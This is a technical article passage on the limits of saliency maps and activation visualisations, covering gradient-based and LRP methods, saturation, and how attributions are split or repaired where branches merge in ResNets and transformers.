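# Limits of saliency maps and activation visualisation in branching networks, on narrow datasets and for fine details

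## What saliency maps and activation visualisations show

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input influences a chosen output of a neural network. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap, bright over the pixels on which the output depends and dark elsewhere. An activation visualisation is a picture of what the units inside a network respond to. Engineers use both to debug models and to check whether a classifier has learned the intended pattern or a coincidental one in its training data. A doctor might use a saliency map to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

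There are dozens of ways to make such pictures, and they often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed saliency methods, drawing on 105 works, and concluded that every method makes assumptions about what counts as influence. In computer vision, "saliency model" can also mean a model that predicts which parts of a scene will catch a person's eye. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) is about networks of that kind. An explanatory saliency map concerns what a network depends on, regardless of where people would look.

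### A small image classifier

For example, a small network might sort 64 × 64 greyscale photographs of glazed tiles into three classes: sound, chipped and cracked. The network is made of layers of units, and each layer turns one array of numbers into another. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number a unit passes on is its activation.

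The first three layers are convolutional. Each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below, and copies of it with the same weights cover every position. The activations from one set of copies form a grid called a channel, or feature map. The network halves the resolution twice by the third layer, which has 32 channels of 16 × 16 activations. It then averages each channel over its 256 positions and combines the 32 averages into three raw scores, called logits, one per class. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Saliency maps usually explain a logit, since the probability of "cracked" can rise merely because the logit for "chipped" fell.

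The gradient of the logit S for "cracked" with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel value xᵢ. Each slope is the rate at which S would change if pixel i changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. Backpropagation computes all 4,096 slopes in one pass from the output back to the input, using the chain rule to combine the slopes of successive layers. Training uses the same procedure to find slopes with respect to the weights, which stay fixed when computing a saliency map.

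### Six saliency methods

The score that a method gives to one pixel, region or internal unit is its attribution. The simplest attribution is the **plain gradient**. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map takes the absolute value:

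Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. What the pixel contributes at its present value is another matter, and **input times gradient** is the cheapest attempt to estimate it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret the product of a pixel's value and its gradient as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For other models, its accuracy depends on how nearly constant the slope stays between zero and the pixel's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local methods, which describe the effect of tiny changes, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

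**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline image x′, often plain black, blend it gradually into the real image x, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. Integrated gradients divides the rise in score from the baseline x′ to the picture x among the pixels, and the pixels' shares add up to exactly S(x) − S(x′). This property is called completeness. In general, a method is complete if its attributions, including any it gives to bias terms, add up to the output it explains. For integrated gradients, that output is measured from the baseline.

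Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input one half, and with the baseline (1, 0), it gives everything to x₂. Each answer is correct for its baseline. The choice of baseline matters for the tiles because, with a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero whatever its gradient, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for a classifier whose best evidence is a dark crack.

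**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient on its way back through a ReLU survives only if the unit was active, that is, if its input z was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a condition on the returning signal g:

g passes if z > 0 and g > 0; otherwise it becomes 0

Guided backpropagation marks pixels that raise the class score through active units that also raise it. The maps are sharp, but they do not show a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and they can miss evidence against the class. Their sharpness is also not good evidence that they reflect what the network has learned, because later researchers found that replacing the network's weights with random numbers barely changes the maps. This check is now known as a randomisation test.

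The coarsest of the six is **Grad-CAM**. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer, the deepest one that still keeps track of position. Let Aᵏ be channel k of that layer and Z its number of positions. They average the gradient over each channel to obtain a weight, then add up the channels by weight and discard negative totals:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ, summed over all positions

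L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

A Grad-CAM map shows which regions hold features that raise the class score. It has the resolution of the layer, which is 16 × 16 for the tile classifier, so each cell covers a block of 4 × 4 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to fit the photograph. On a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM separated them. They also found that the Grad-CAM map located the cat easily but was too coarse to show why the network had called it a "tiger cat" in particular.

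**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to hand back through the layers without loss. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ returns it to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. With aᵢ for the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ for the weight from i to j:

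Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Repeating this down to the input layer gives each pixel a share of the score. LRP is a family of algorithms, because Bach and colleagues define it by the constraint that relevance is conserved, and many rules satisfy that constraint. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero.

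Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, LRP's ε-rule gives the same attributions as input times gradient, so finding that the two agree confirms nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently, while Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as safe from this problem. Where the equality proved by Ancona and colleagues holds, with bias terms counted, the attributions depend only on the function, because gradients do. With other rules or activation functions, the wiring can matter too.

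### When a unit saturates

A unit has saturated when its output stays flat, or nearly so, as its input changes. Its gradient is then close to zero even if the unit carries the decisive evidence. Strip the tile classifier down to three pixels, with darkness counted from 0 for white glaze to 3 for black, and let the logit for "cracked" be

S = 4 · [1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] + x₂ + 2x₃

where x₁ lies on the crack, x₂ in a shadow and x₃ on the rim. The crack term, a scaled version of an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, climbs from 0 to 4 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 4 from there on. For a photograph with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 1, the logit is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A blank white tile scores 0 and serves as the baseline.

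| Method | Crack (x₁ = 2) | Shadow (x₂ = 3) | Rim (x₃ = 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients each rank a different pixel first. The gradient is largest at the rim, where the slope is steepest, and input times gradient is largest at the shadow, because the pixel there is so dark. Both give the crack zero, although it contributes the most to the score, because the slope is zero at x₁ = 2. Integrated gradients gives the crack 4, because its path passes through the region where the crack term is still rising. The slope is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 2, which is multiplied by the pixel's value of 2. LRP under the basic rule, with biases counted, gives the pixels 0, 3 and 2 and the remaining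 4 to the bias, so its attributions add up to the score even though the crack gets zero.

Another way to test the crack pixel's importance is to cover it and measure the change in the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) tested image classifiers by occluding portions of the input. This works in the crack example, where the logit falls from 9 to 5, but it fails when evidence is redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output reaches its maximum once their sum reaches 1. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input an attribution of one half. Two neighbouring pixels of the same crack could easily be redundant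 in this way.

The same paper gives an example of the opposite fault. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 receives an input just above 10, so its output is barely above zero. Input times gradient nevertheless assigns a contribution of slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. If the input is just below 10, both contributions are 0.

Saturation also occurs in trained networks. In a 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. On the sequence they show, input times gradient missed GATA, while DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, marked both patterns. This is a single example, chosen by DeepLIFT's developers. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) provides more controlled evidence from hand-built recurrent networks in which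 a parameter sets the degree of saturation. Integrated gradients withstood saturation much better than input times gradient did, and saturation also impaired LRP.

### Three kinds of activation visualisation

A saliency map starts from an output and works back to the input. Activation visualisations start from a unit somewhere in the middle.

An **activation map** shows the activations of one channel for one input. In the last convolutional layer of the tile classifier, it is a 16 × 16 picture in which a bright cell means the channel responds strongly at that position. That response may not affect the answer, because the final layer may give the channel a weight of zero for "cracked". Grad-CAM is in effect a sum of activation maps, weighted using the gradient.

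**Dataset examples** are the inputs from a dataset that activate a unit most strongly. To find them, researchers run every photograph through the network, record the unit's activation and keep the top few, often cropped to the patch that caused the response. Their great advantage is that they are real images. But if every cracked tile in the dataset also has a shadow along the crack, the top photographs will contain both, and nobody can tell from them whether the unit detects the crack or the shadow.

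**Activation maximisation** builds an input from scratch. Starting from a blank or noisy image, it follows the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to the pixels and adjusts them step by step, with the weights fixed, to approach

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λ‖x‖²]

The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets how heavily. Simonyan and colleagues used this objective with a class logit in place of a(x). *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose title much of the literature uses as the technique's name, lists other targets, including a unit at one position and a whole channel. It argues for using optimisation to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. Without a constraint on the image, however, optimisation produces mostly high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but never occurs in photographs. Every legible picture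 therefore depends on the constraint as well as the unit, and the stronger the constraint, the harder it is to tell how much it contributed.

### Kinds of branching

The tile classifier is a chain, in which each layer feeds only the next, but most modern networks are branching networks. They have parallel paths that later merge, or several inputs or outputs. Branches merge by addition, concatenation or multiplication, and at each merge a saliency method has to divide the credit among them.

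The most common branch is the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past one or more layers and combines it with their output. ResNet, an image classifier that can have hundreds of layers, consists largely of blocks that compute y = x + F(x), where F stands for the skipped layers. In such a network, evidence of a crack can reach the final layers partly through F and partly through the skip connections.

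Inception networks pass the same input through parallel branches that process it at different scales. One branch might use small filters, which suit a hairline crack, while another uses larger filters, which suit a chipped corner. The network then concatenates the branches' output channels.

U-Net is designed for a different task, segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image to a coarse summary, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges the summary again. Links at each resolution copy feature maps from the encoder to the decoder. The coarse path can detect that a tile is cracked, while the links provide the detail needed to trace the crack exactly. U-Net also has an output for each pixel, so it is no longer obvious which output to explain.

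When a network multiplies two signals instead of adding them, the effect of each depends on the value of the other. In a gate, a unit with an activation between 0 and 1 multiplies another signal to control how much of it passes through. Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2016 that the functions commonly used for gates have almost no gradient when the gate is close to fully open or fully shut, which is where it matters most. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, rely on attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum of signals from other positions, with weights computed from the input. The input can therefore affect the output through the signals or through their weights.

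Finally, a network may take several inputs. A Siamese network passes two images through the same layers, with the same weights, and compares the results. It could detect differences between a photograph of a tile and one taken when the tile was new. A saliency map over only one of the photographs would not show how the other affected the result.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A saliency map is plausible if it marks what a person would expect to matter, and faithful if it marks what the network uses. Suppose someone photographed all the cracked tiles on a grey bench and the others on a white one, and the classifier learned to tell them apart by the bench. A faithful map would then highlight the bench and look wrong, while a map that highlighted the crack would look right even though the classifier does not use the crack.

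Much of the early evidence for saliency methods concerned whether the maps matched what people expected. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest regions of their maps and compared them with the labelled positions of objects in ImageNet photographs. For the classifier VGG-16, Grad-CAM's box for the top prediction was wrong in 56.5% of cases, against 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient. This comparison is useful for locating objects, but it tests explanations only if the network relies on the object alone. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly used by Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients also marked pixels of the leaf. The network may have used the leaf as evidence, but a comparison with a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as an error.

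Removing pixels and measuring how the score changes is a more direct test of faithfulness, but the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors caused by the altered data, the model and the saliency method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Axioms rule out some methods but don't identify a single correct one. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so at least some of those maps must mislead anyone who assumes they all measure the same thing.

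### Three difficult conditions

Three conditions make an unfaithful map especially hard to recognise. In a branching network, a map computed along one path can leave out evidence that reached the output by another. A narrow dataset is one whose examples, however many, vary little in the respects that matter for the task. A network trained on such data can rely on anything that regularly accompanies the right answer, so a sensible-looking map may reflect a coincidence that nothing in the data would expose. When the decision depends on fine details, such as a crack one pixel wide, the evidence can be smaller than a single cell of the map. The map then marks the right area whether or not the network used the crack.

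## Computing saliency where branches merge

A saliency method works backwards from the output, so it reaches the point where branches merge before the point where they fork. At a merge, it divides the attribution between the branches, and the right way to do this depends on how the network combined them. At a fork, where one signal fed two branches, it adds the attributions from both.

Saliency is easiest to compute when branches merge by concatenation, which places their channels side by side. Each channel of the result comes from exactly one branch, so all of its attribution goes back to that branch. Addition, multiplication and division combine values from different branches into a single number. Of these three, only addition preserves the total when an ordinary gradient-based method passes attribution back to the branches.

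### Addition, multiplication and division

Suppose two branches receive the same pixel value x. One computes 2x and the other passes x on unchanged, so at x = 3 they carry 6 and 3. Input times gradient then gives the pixel these attributions:

| Merge | Output | Slope at x = 3 | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2x) + (x) | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| (2x) · (x) | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| (2x) / (x) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

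Input times gradient, summed over all inputs, equals the output when the two branches are added, twice the output when they are multiplied and zero when one is divided by the other. In a network without biases, this total equals the output only if raising every input by 1% also raises the output by 1%. Each branch meets this condition, and so does their sum, but their product rises by about 2% and their quotient doesn't change.

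Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved the general result. Their version of completeness counts the biases bᵢ as well as the inputs:

f(x) = (∂f/∂x) · x + Σᵢ (∂f/∂bᵢ) · bᵢ

Linear layers, convolutions, average pooling and ReLUs all satisfy this equation, except at the exact points where a ReLU switches on or off. So does any chain or sum of these parts, including one with skip connections. If two complete branches f₁ and f₂ are multiplied, the product rule counts the output once through each branch, giving 2f₁f₂. If f₁ is divided by f₂, the quotient rule gives f₁/f₂ − f₁/f₂ = 0. Mehri and colleagues think this is why gradient-based methods worked well for convolutional networks and badly for transformers.

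Input times gradient can misrank pixels when some paths go through a multiplication and others avoid it, because it doubles only the attributions that pass through the multiplication. Doubling every attribution would leave the ranking unchanged. Let the score be S = (2a)(a) + b, with pixel values a = 3 and b = 20. Pixel a supplies 18 of the 38 points and pixel b supplies 20, but input times gradient gives them 36 and 20, which reverses their order. The error compounds with depth, so a path through ten multiplications is overweighted by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 relative to a path that skips all ten.

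### When branches oppose each other

A correct total can still hide a branch. Consider two branches joined by addition:

S = 2x + ReLU(12 − 2x)

At x = 3, each branch contributes 6 to the output of 12. Their slopes, 2 and −2, cancel, so the gradient with respect to x is zero and the pixel gets no attribution. The bias of 12 inside the ReLU gets all the attribution, so completeness holds. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives the pixel no attribution, because the output is 12 at the baseline too. Both methods give the pixel zero even though removing either branch would halve the output.

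The zero is accurate for the pixel, since any value between 0 and 6 gives the same score, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at that score. Attributions computed at the ends of the two branches, just before the merge, are 6 and 6, which shows that both branches matter. The network may therefore process an area even if that area is blank in a map of the input.

A related cancellation occurs in attention. The attention weights come from a softmax over one score per position, so raising one position's score lowers the weight on all the others. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Raising the first score only moves weight between two identical values, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero.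 Removing the first score doesn't change the output either, because the softmax shifts its weight to the second position. Only removing both scores changes the output. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient of a score approaches zero whenever all the positions with substantial weight affect the output equally.

### Repairing the backward pass in a transformer

Transformers multiply and divide branches in nearly every layer. Attention multiplies signals, called values, by weights. Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate computed from that same input. Many recent models also use SwiGLU, which multiplies two parallel branches. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations at a position and divides by their standard deviation.

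LayerNorm distorts input-times-gradient saliency the most. Doubling all the activations at a position also doubles their standard deviation, so the layer's output barely changes. Input times gradient, summed over those activations, is therefore almost zero. The remainder comes from ε, a tiny constant that LayerNorm includes to avoid dividing by zero.

Integrated gradients is complete in theory, but LayerNorm breaks completeness in practice. On the path from an all-zero baseline to the real activations, LayerNorm's output jumps near the start and then stays flat. Evenly spaced steps can miss the jump, and Mehri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the computed attributions approach zero as LayerNorm's ε approaches zero. They measured the gap between the summed attributions and the output on seven vision transformers. The average gap was 6.2 for integrated gradients with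 50 steps and 8.3 for input times gradient.

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. It can treat a branch as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it, or scale the gradients of both branches so that their shares add up to one.

| Operation | Fault in the ordinary gradient | LibraGrad's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Also flows through the nonlinear weights | Hold the weights constant and pass the gradient through the values |
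| GELU and SiLU | Also flows through the gate | Hold the gate constant |
| SwiGLU | Counts both branches in full | Halve the gradient of each branch |
| LayerNorm | Cancels almost completely | Hold the standard deviation constant |

In the example at x = 3, halving reduces the product's attribution from 36 to 18, and holding the denominator constant raises the quotient's from 0 to 2. Each now equals its operation's output. Halving is preferable when both branches are complete, because it keeps information from each. When one branch is not complete, as with attention weights, holding it constant restores the total but ignores that branch.

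The changes take little code. In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, `detach()` turns a signal into a constant for the backward pass. Replacing a product `y` with `0.5*y + (0.5*y).detach()` leaves its value unchanged and halves its gradient.

To test whether the repairs improved the maps, Mehri and colleagues deleted image patches in order of attribution, highest first, and recorded how quickly the network's predictions changed from the original ones. Their score is 100 minus the area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better. Most of the tests used FullGrad+, which sums input times gradient at every layer and adds the attributions of the biases. On ImageNet photographs with ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, LibraGrad raised the FullGrad+ score from 44.2 to 63.1, compared with 26.5 for deleting patches in random order. Across seven other transformers, the average FullGrad+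 score rose from 40.6 to 64.2.

Completeness alone did not produce those gains. With the same repairs, input times gradient on ViT-B rose only from 34.4 to 38.6. On the EVA2-S model, the total for one LRP variant for transformers missed the output by more than 1,200, yet the method still scored 48.0 on the deletion test, the same as unrepaired FullGrad+. The deletion test depends only on the ranking of patches, so a map with a reasonable ranking can score well even if its total is far from the output.

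The repairs did not improve every result, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. On ViT-B with a set of X-rays, the repairs lowered the score of input times gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. They also lowered the score of a Grad-CAM variant on DeiT3-H from 60.3 to 46.7 in a test of how well the maps matched object outlines.

The repairs also depend on each other. On EVA2-S, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all of them and 48.0 with none. Leaving out only the LayerNorm repair lowered the score to 49.9, but leaving out both it and the attention repair gave 61.2. Repairing attention without LayerNorm may therefore produce a worse map than repairing neither. The repair to GELU and SiLU made almost no difference, probably because their gates are usually close to fully open or fully shut.

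Holding the attention weights constant is the most questionable of these repairs. Suppose one patch of a tile photograph causes the network to attend to a second patch, which contains a crack. With the weights held constant, the second patch gets credit for the crack, but the first gets none for directing attention to it. Edin and colleagues object that this discards potentially crucial information. Their method, GIM, lets the gradient flow through the weights and halves it at each multiplication. It also holds LayerNorm's divisor constant, and it flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that positions with similar values no longer cancel out.

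Tests on language models have not settled the matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, held attention weights constant, as LibraGrad does, and halved gradients at multiplications. They used the resulting attributions to rank internal units of Llama 3.1 8B by their role in matching verbs to subjects, then kept the top-ranked units in the original model and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 units were enough to preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The ranking was also better than one from integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes instead of one. Arora and colleagues and Edin and colleagues treat attention weights in opposite ways, yet both report leading results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method finds the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

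### Splitting relevance at a skip connection

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which hands the output back through the layers in shares, needs a rule for dividing relevance at each addition. Suppose relevance of 10 reaches a unit whose skip connection supplies 3 and whose residual block, the layers that the connection skips, supplies −1. The unit's value is 2. There are three obvious ways to divide the 10:

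- Symmetric splitting gives each branch half.
- Ratio-based splitting divides it in proportion to the absolute values, 3 and 1.
- Signed splitting, which is LRP's basic rule, divides it in proportion to the contributions themselves, so the shares are 10 · 3/2 and 10 · (−1)/2.

| Split | Skip 3, block −1 | Skip 3, block −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Ratio-based | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5.1 and 4.9 |
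| Signed | 15 and −5 | 300 and −290 |

Each set of shares adds up to 10, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. But the residual block lowered the unit's value from 3 to 2, and only signed splitting gives it a negative share. Absolute values hide this reduction. With ratio-based splitting, the pixels that feed the block receive positive relevance and appear in the map as evidence for the class, although they lowered this unit's value.

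The right-hand column shows why absolute values are preferable. When the branches nearly cancel, signed splitting divides by a number close to zero and produces very large shares of opposite sign. A few such units can dominate a map. Shares based on absolute values always lie between zero and the full amount.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) compared the symmetric and ratio-based rules on ResNet-50 in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with skip connections. Some of these connections pass their input on unchanged, while others resize it to match the block's output. Otsuki and colleagues chose ratio-based splitting for both kinds. Inside the layers, they used a version of LRP that ignores negative weights, so their maps also lose evidence against the class there.

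They scored the maps by inserting pixels into a blank image in order of attribution, then deleting them from the full image in the same order. The insertion-deletion score is the difference between the areas under the two probability curves, which depends partly on how the network reacts to such unnatural images. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Insertion-deletion score |
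|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −1.1 |
| Plain LRP | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.7 |
| Score-CAM | 35.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.1 |
| Otsuki and colleagues' LRP | 54.5 |

On photographs of 200 bird species, the new method scored 58.2, while the best alternative, Score-CAM, scored 45.7. Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that computes its channel weights by masking the image.

Much of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from a step unrelated to skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues found that their raw maps concentrated too much relevance in irrelevant regions, so they quantised the maps, rounding the values to a small number of evenly spaced levels. In the variant on which they tested this step, it raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Without it, that variant scored barely higher than Grad-CAM.

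The choice of splitting rule mattered much less. With quantisation, and with relevance passing through every skip connection, symmetric splitting scored 0.517 and ratio-based splitting 0.545. When the unchanged skip connections received no relevance, both rules scored 0.510. The comparison did not include signed splitting, so it does not show whether hiding opposition improves or harms the map.

Rounding adds no information about which pixels matter, so it is surprising that it helps. It only creates ties between pixels, which the software then has to insert or delete in some other order, often row by row, so neighbouring pixels may appear or disappear together. This could make the altered images easier for the network to recognise, in which case part of the gain would come from the scoring procedure. A fair comparison would quantise the Grad-CAM maps too, but the published results don't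 include a score for this.

Simple splits remain common. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) divides relevance evenly at residual additions. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, criticise such fixed rules and let the split vary with the image. They multiply each branch's activations by the gradient, take absolute values and add them up over the whole layer, which gives one ratio per layer. This accounts for how strongly the output depends on each activation, but it hides opposition, as ratio-based splitting does. It also gives every position in the layer the same split, even if the residual block changed one patch heavily and another hardly at all.

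Merges don't strictly need a special rule. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) copies the units at the start of a skip connection into each of the skipped layers and connects the copies with weights of one. This turns the network into an ordinary chain, so whatever rule LRP applies to the other layers also covers the merge. For the example above, the basic rule gives 15 and −5.

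### Rescaling the branches or following one of them

Dividing by small values causes problems throughout LRP, and residual networks make them worse. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) report that the ε-rule overflowed on ResNet-50 because these divisions accumulated. Avoiding the overflow required an ε above 1, which was large enough to spoil the maps.

Their alternative, Relative LRP, multiplies each input by its weight and by the relevance of the unit it feeds, then divides by the number of inputs instead of their weighted sum. The total relevance no longer matches the output, but in a chain of layers it is off by the same factor for every pixel, so the pixels keep their ranking. This is no longer true at a skip connection, because the relevance that goes through the residual block changes scale at each of several layers, while the relevance on an unchanged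 skip connection keeps its size. Nyiri and Gibaru found that adding the two without rescaling produced visible artefacts.

Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch before adding, so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end. Suppose relevance of 10 enters the residual block from above, and the attributions that emerge below are 0.015 and 0.005. They total 0.02, so the method multiplies them by 500 to get 7.5 and 2.5. This works well when the attributions have the same sign. If they were 4.00 and −3.98, they would also total 0.02, and the same factor would turn them into 2,000 and −1,990. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that the method still divides by small values at skip connections. Rescaling also does not determine how much relevance each branch should have received at the merge.

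To evaluate the method, they kept a given percentage of pixels, those with the strongest attributions, blacked out the rest and measured the network's accuracy. In a test on cats and dogs with 15% of the input values kept, accuracy was 0.81 for Relative LRP and 0.62 for the next-best version of LRP. That network was based on VGG-16, which has no skip connections, so the result supports the basic rule more than the treatment of merges. Relative LRP also did better on ResNet-50, but only against one other family of LRP rules, since the others had failed to produce usable maps.

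*CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) traces the strongest contributions back from the predicted class to a set of pixel locations, which it blurs into a heatmap. At a ResNet addition, it follows only the branch that contributed more, instead of dividing saliency between the two. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the other branch −1, it follows the skip connection, and it would do the same if the other branch contributed 2.9. At a concatenation in an Inception network, it doesn't have to choose, and follows the one branch that produced the channel. The same applies to DenseNet, where each layer receives the concatenated outputs of all the earlier ones.

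A single path is easy to follow, and the method avoids dividing by small numbers. However, the map omits a branch that contributed almost as much as the strongest one, and because the map is a set of locations, it has no total to compare with the output. Mopuri and colleagues judged the maps by whether a box around the marked pixels matched the labelled object. On ResNet-101, the method's error rate was 54.3%, compared with 64.8% for Grad-CAM and 48.3% for CAM, an older method that weights the last feature maps by the final layer's weights. On DenseNet-121, the error rates were 56.7%, 75.3% and 55.4%, respectively. The method could therefore still find objects despite dropping branches, but this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

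Mopuri and colleagues altered photographs almost imperceptibly so that the network gave a wrong label, and CNN Fixations still marked the original object. They count this as robustness. For someone trying to find out why the label changed, it could equally be a failure, since the decisive change may have come through many weaker contributions that the method dropped.

### Checking the totals at each merge

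A short numerical test catches most mistakes in how a complete method handles merges. For one image and one logit, the test compares the sum of the attributions at the output of a merge with the sum across the ends of all the branches that enter it. Both sums are signed and cover all channels and positions. They should agree apart from rounding, once any relevance assigned to biases is included. At a fork, the attribution of the shared signal should equal the sum of the attributions that the branches return.

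For input times gradient, the size of a mismatch often indicates its cause. If the branches' total is twice the merge's, the backward pass has counted both sides of a multiplication in full. A total near zero suggests a division, most likely in a normalisation layer. With integrated gradients, the total to compare is the change from the baseline, and using more steps may reduce the mismatch. The test doesn't apply to methods such as Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations, which aren't designed to satisfy completeness.

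Where a network forks, LRP must add the relevances that return from each branch to conserve the total. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) applies LRP to a network that predicts how much longer a piece of equipment will last. The network concatenates its inputs and sends the result to both a recurrent layer and a skip connection. The published rule averages the two relevances that return instead of adding them, so half the relevance is lost. This doesn't change the ranking of the inputs if they all pass through that point. If some inputs bypassed it, they would look twice as important as they should relative to the others.

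Comparing only the final map with the output can miss errors that offset each other. If one layer has an uncorrected multiplication and another an average, any path through both has a factor of 2 · ½ = 1, while paths through only one of them are wrong. Otsuki and colleagues summed the relevance at three depths of ResNet-50 for 100 images, and the sums matched the predicted probability at each depth. This is good evidence that their code conserves relevance, but not evidence for ratio-based splitting, since symmetric and signed splitting would also have passed.

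The split can be tested by computing the same attribution in different ways and comparing the results. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer, combines the results and compares them with an attribution computed across the whole layer. Agreement depended on the baselines chosen, so a mismatch can come from a poor baseline as well as a faulty split.

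A more direct check is to set one branch to zero and run the rest of the network again. In the example with contributions of 3 and −1, removing the residual block raises the unit from 2 to 3. If the unit supports the class and the logit rises too, the block was lowering the class logit for this image. Even though the totals agree, giving the block a positive share of 2.5 is then misleading.

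## Choosing the layer, input and output to explain in a branching network

Every saliency map depends on the choice of which output to explain, at which layer to compute the attributions and, if the network has several inputs, which of them to map.

### The layer

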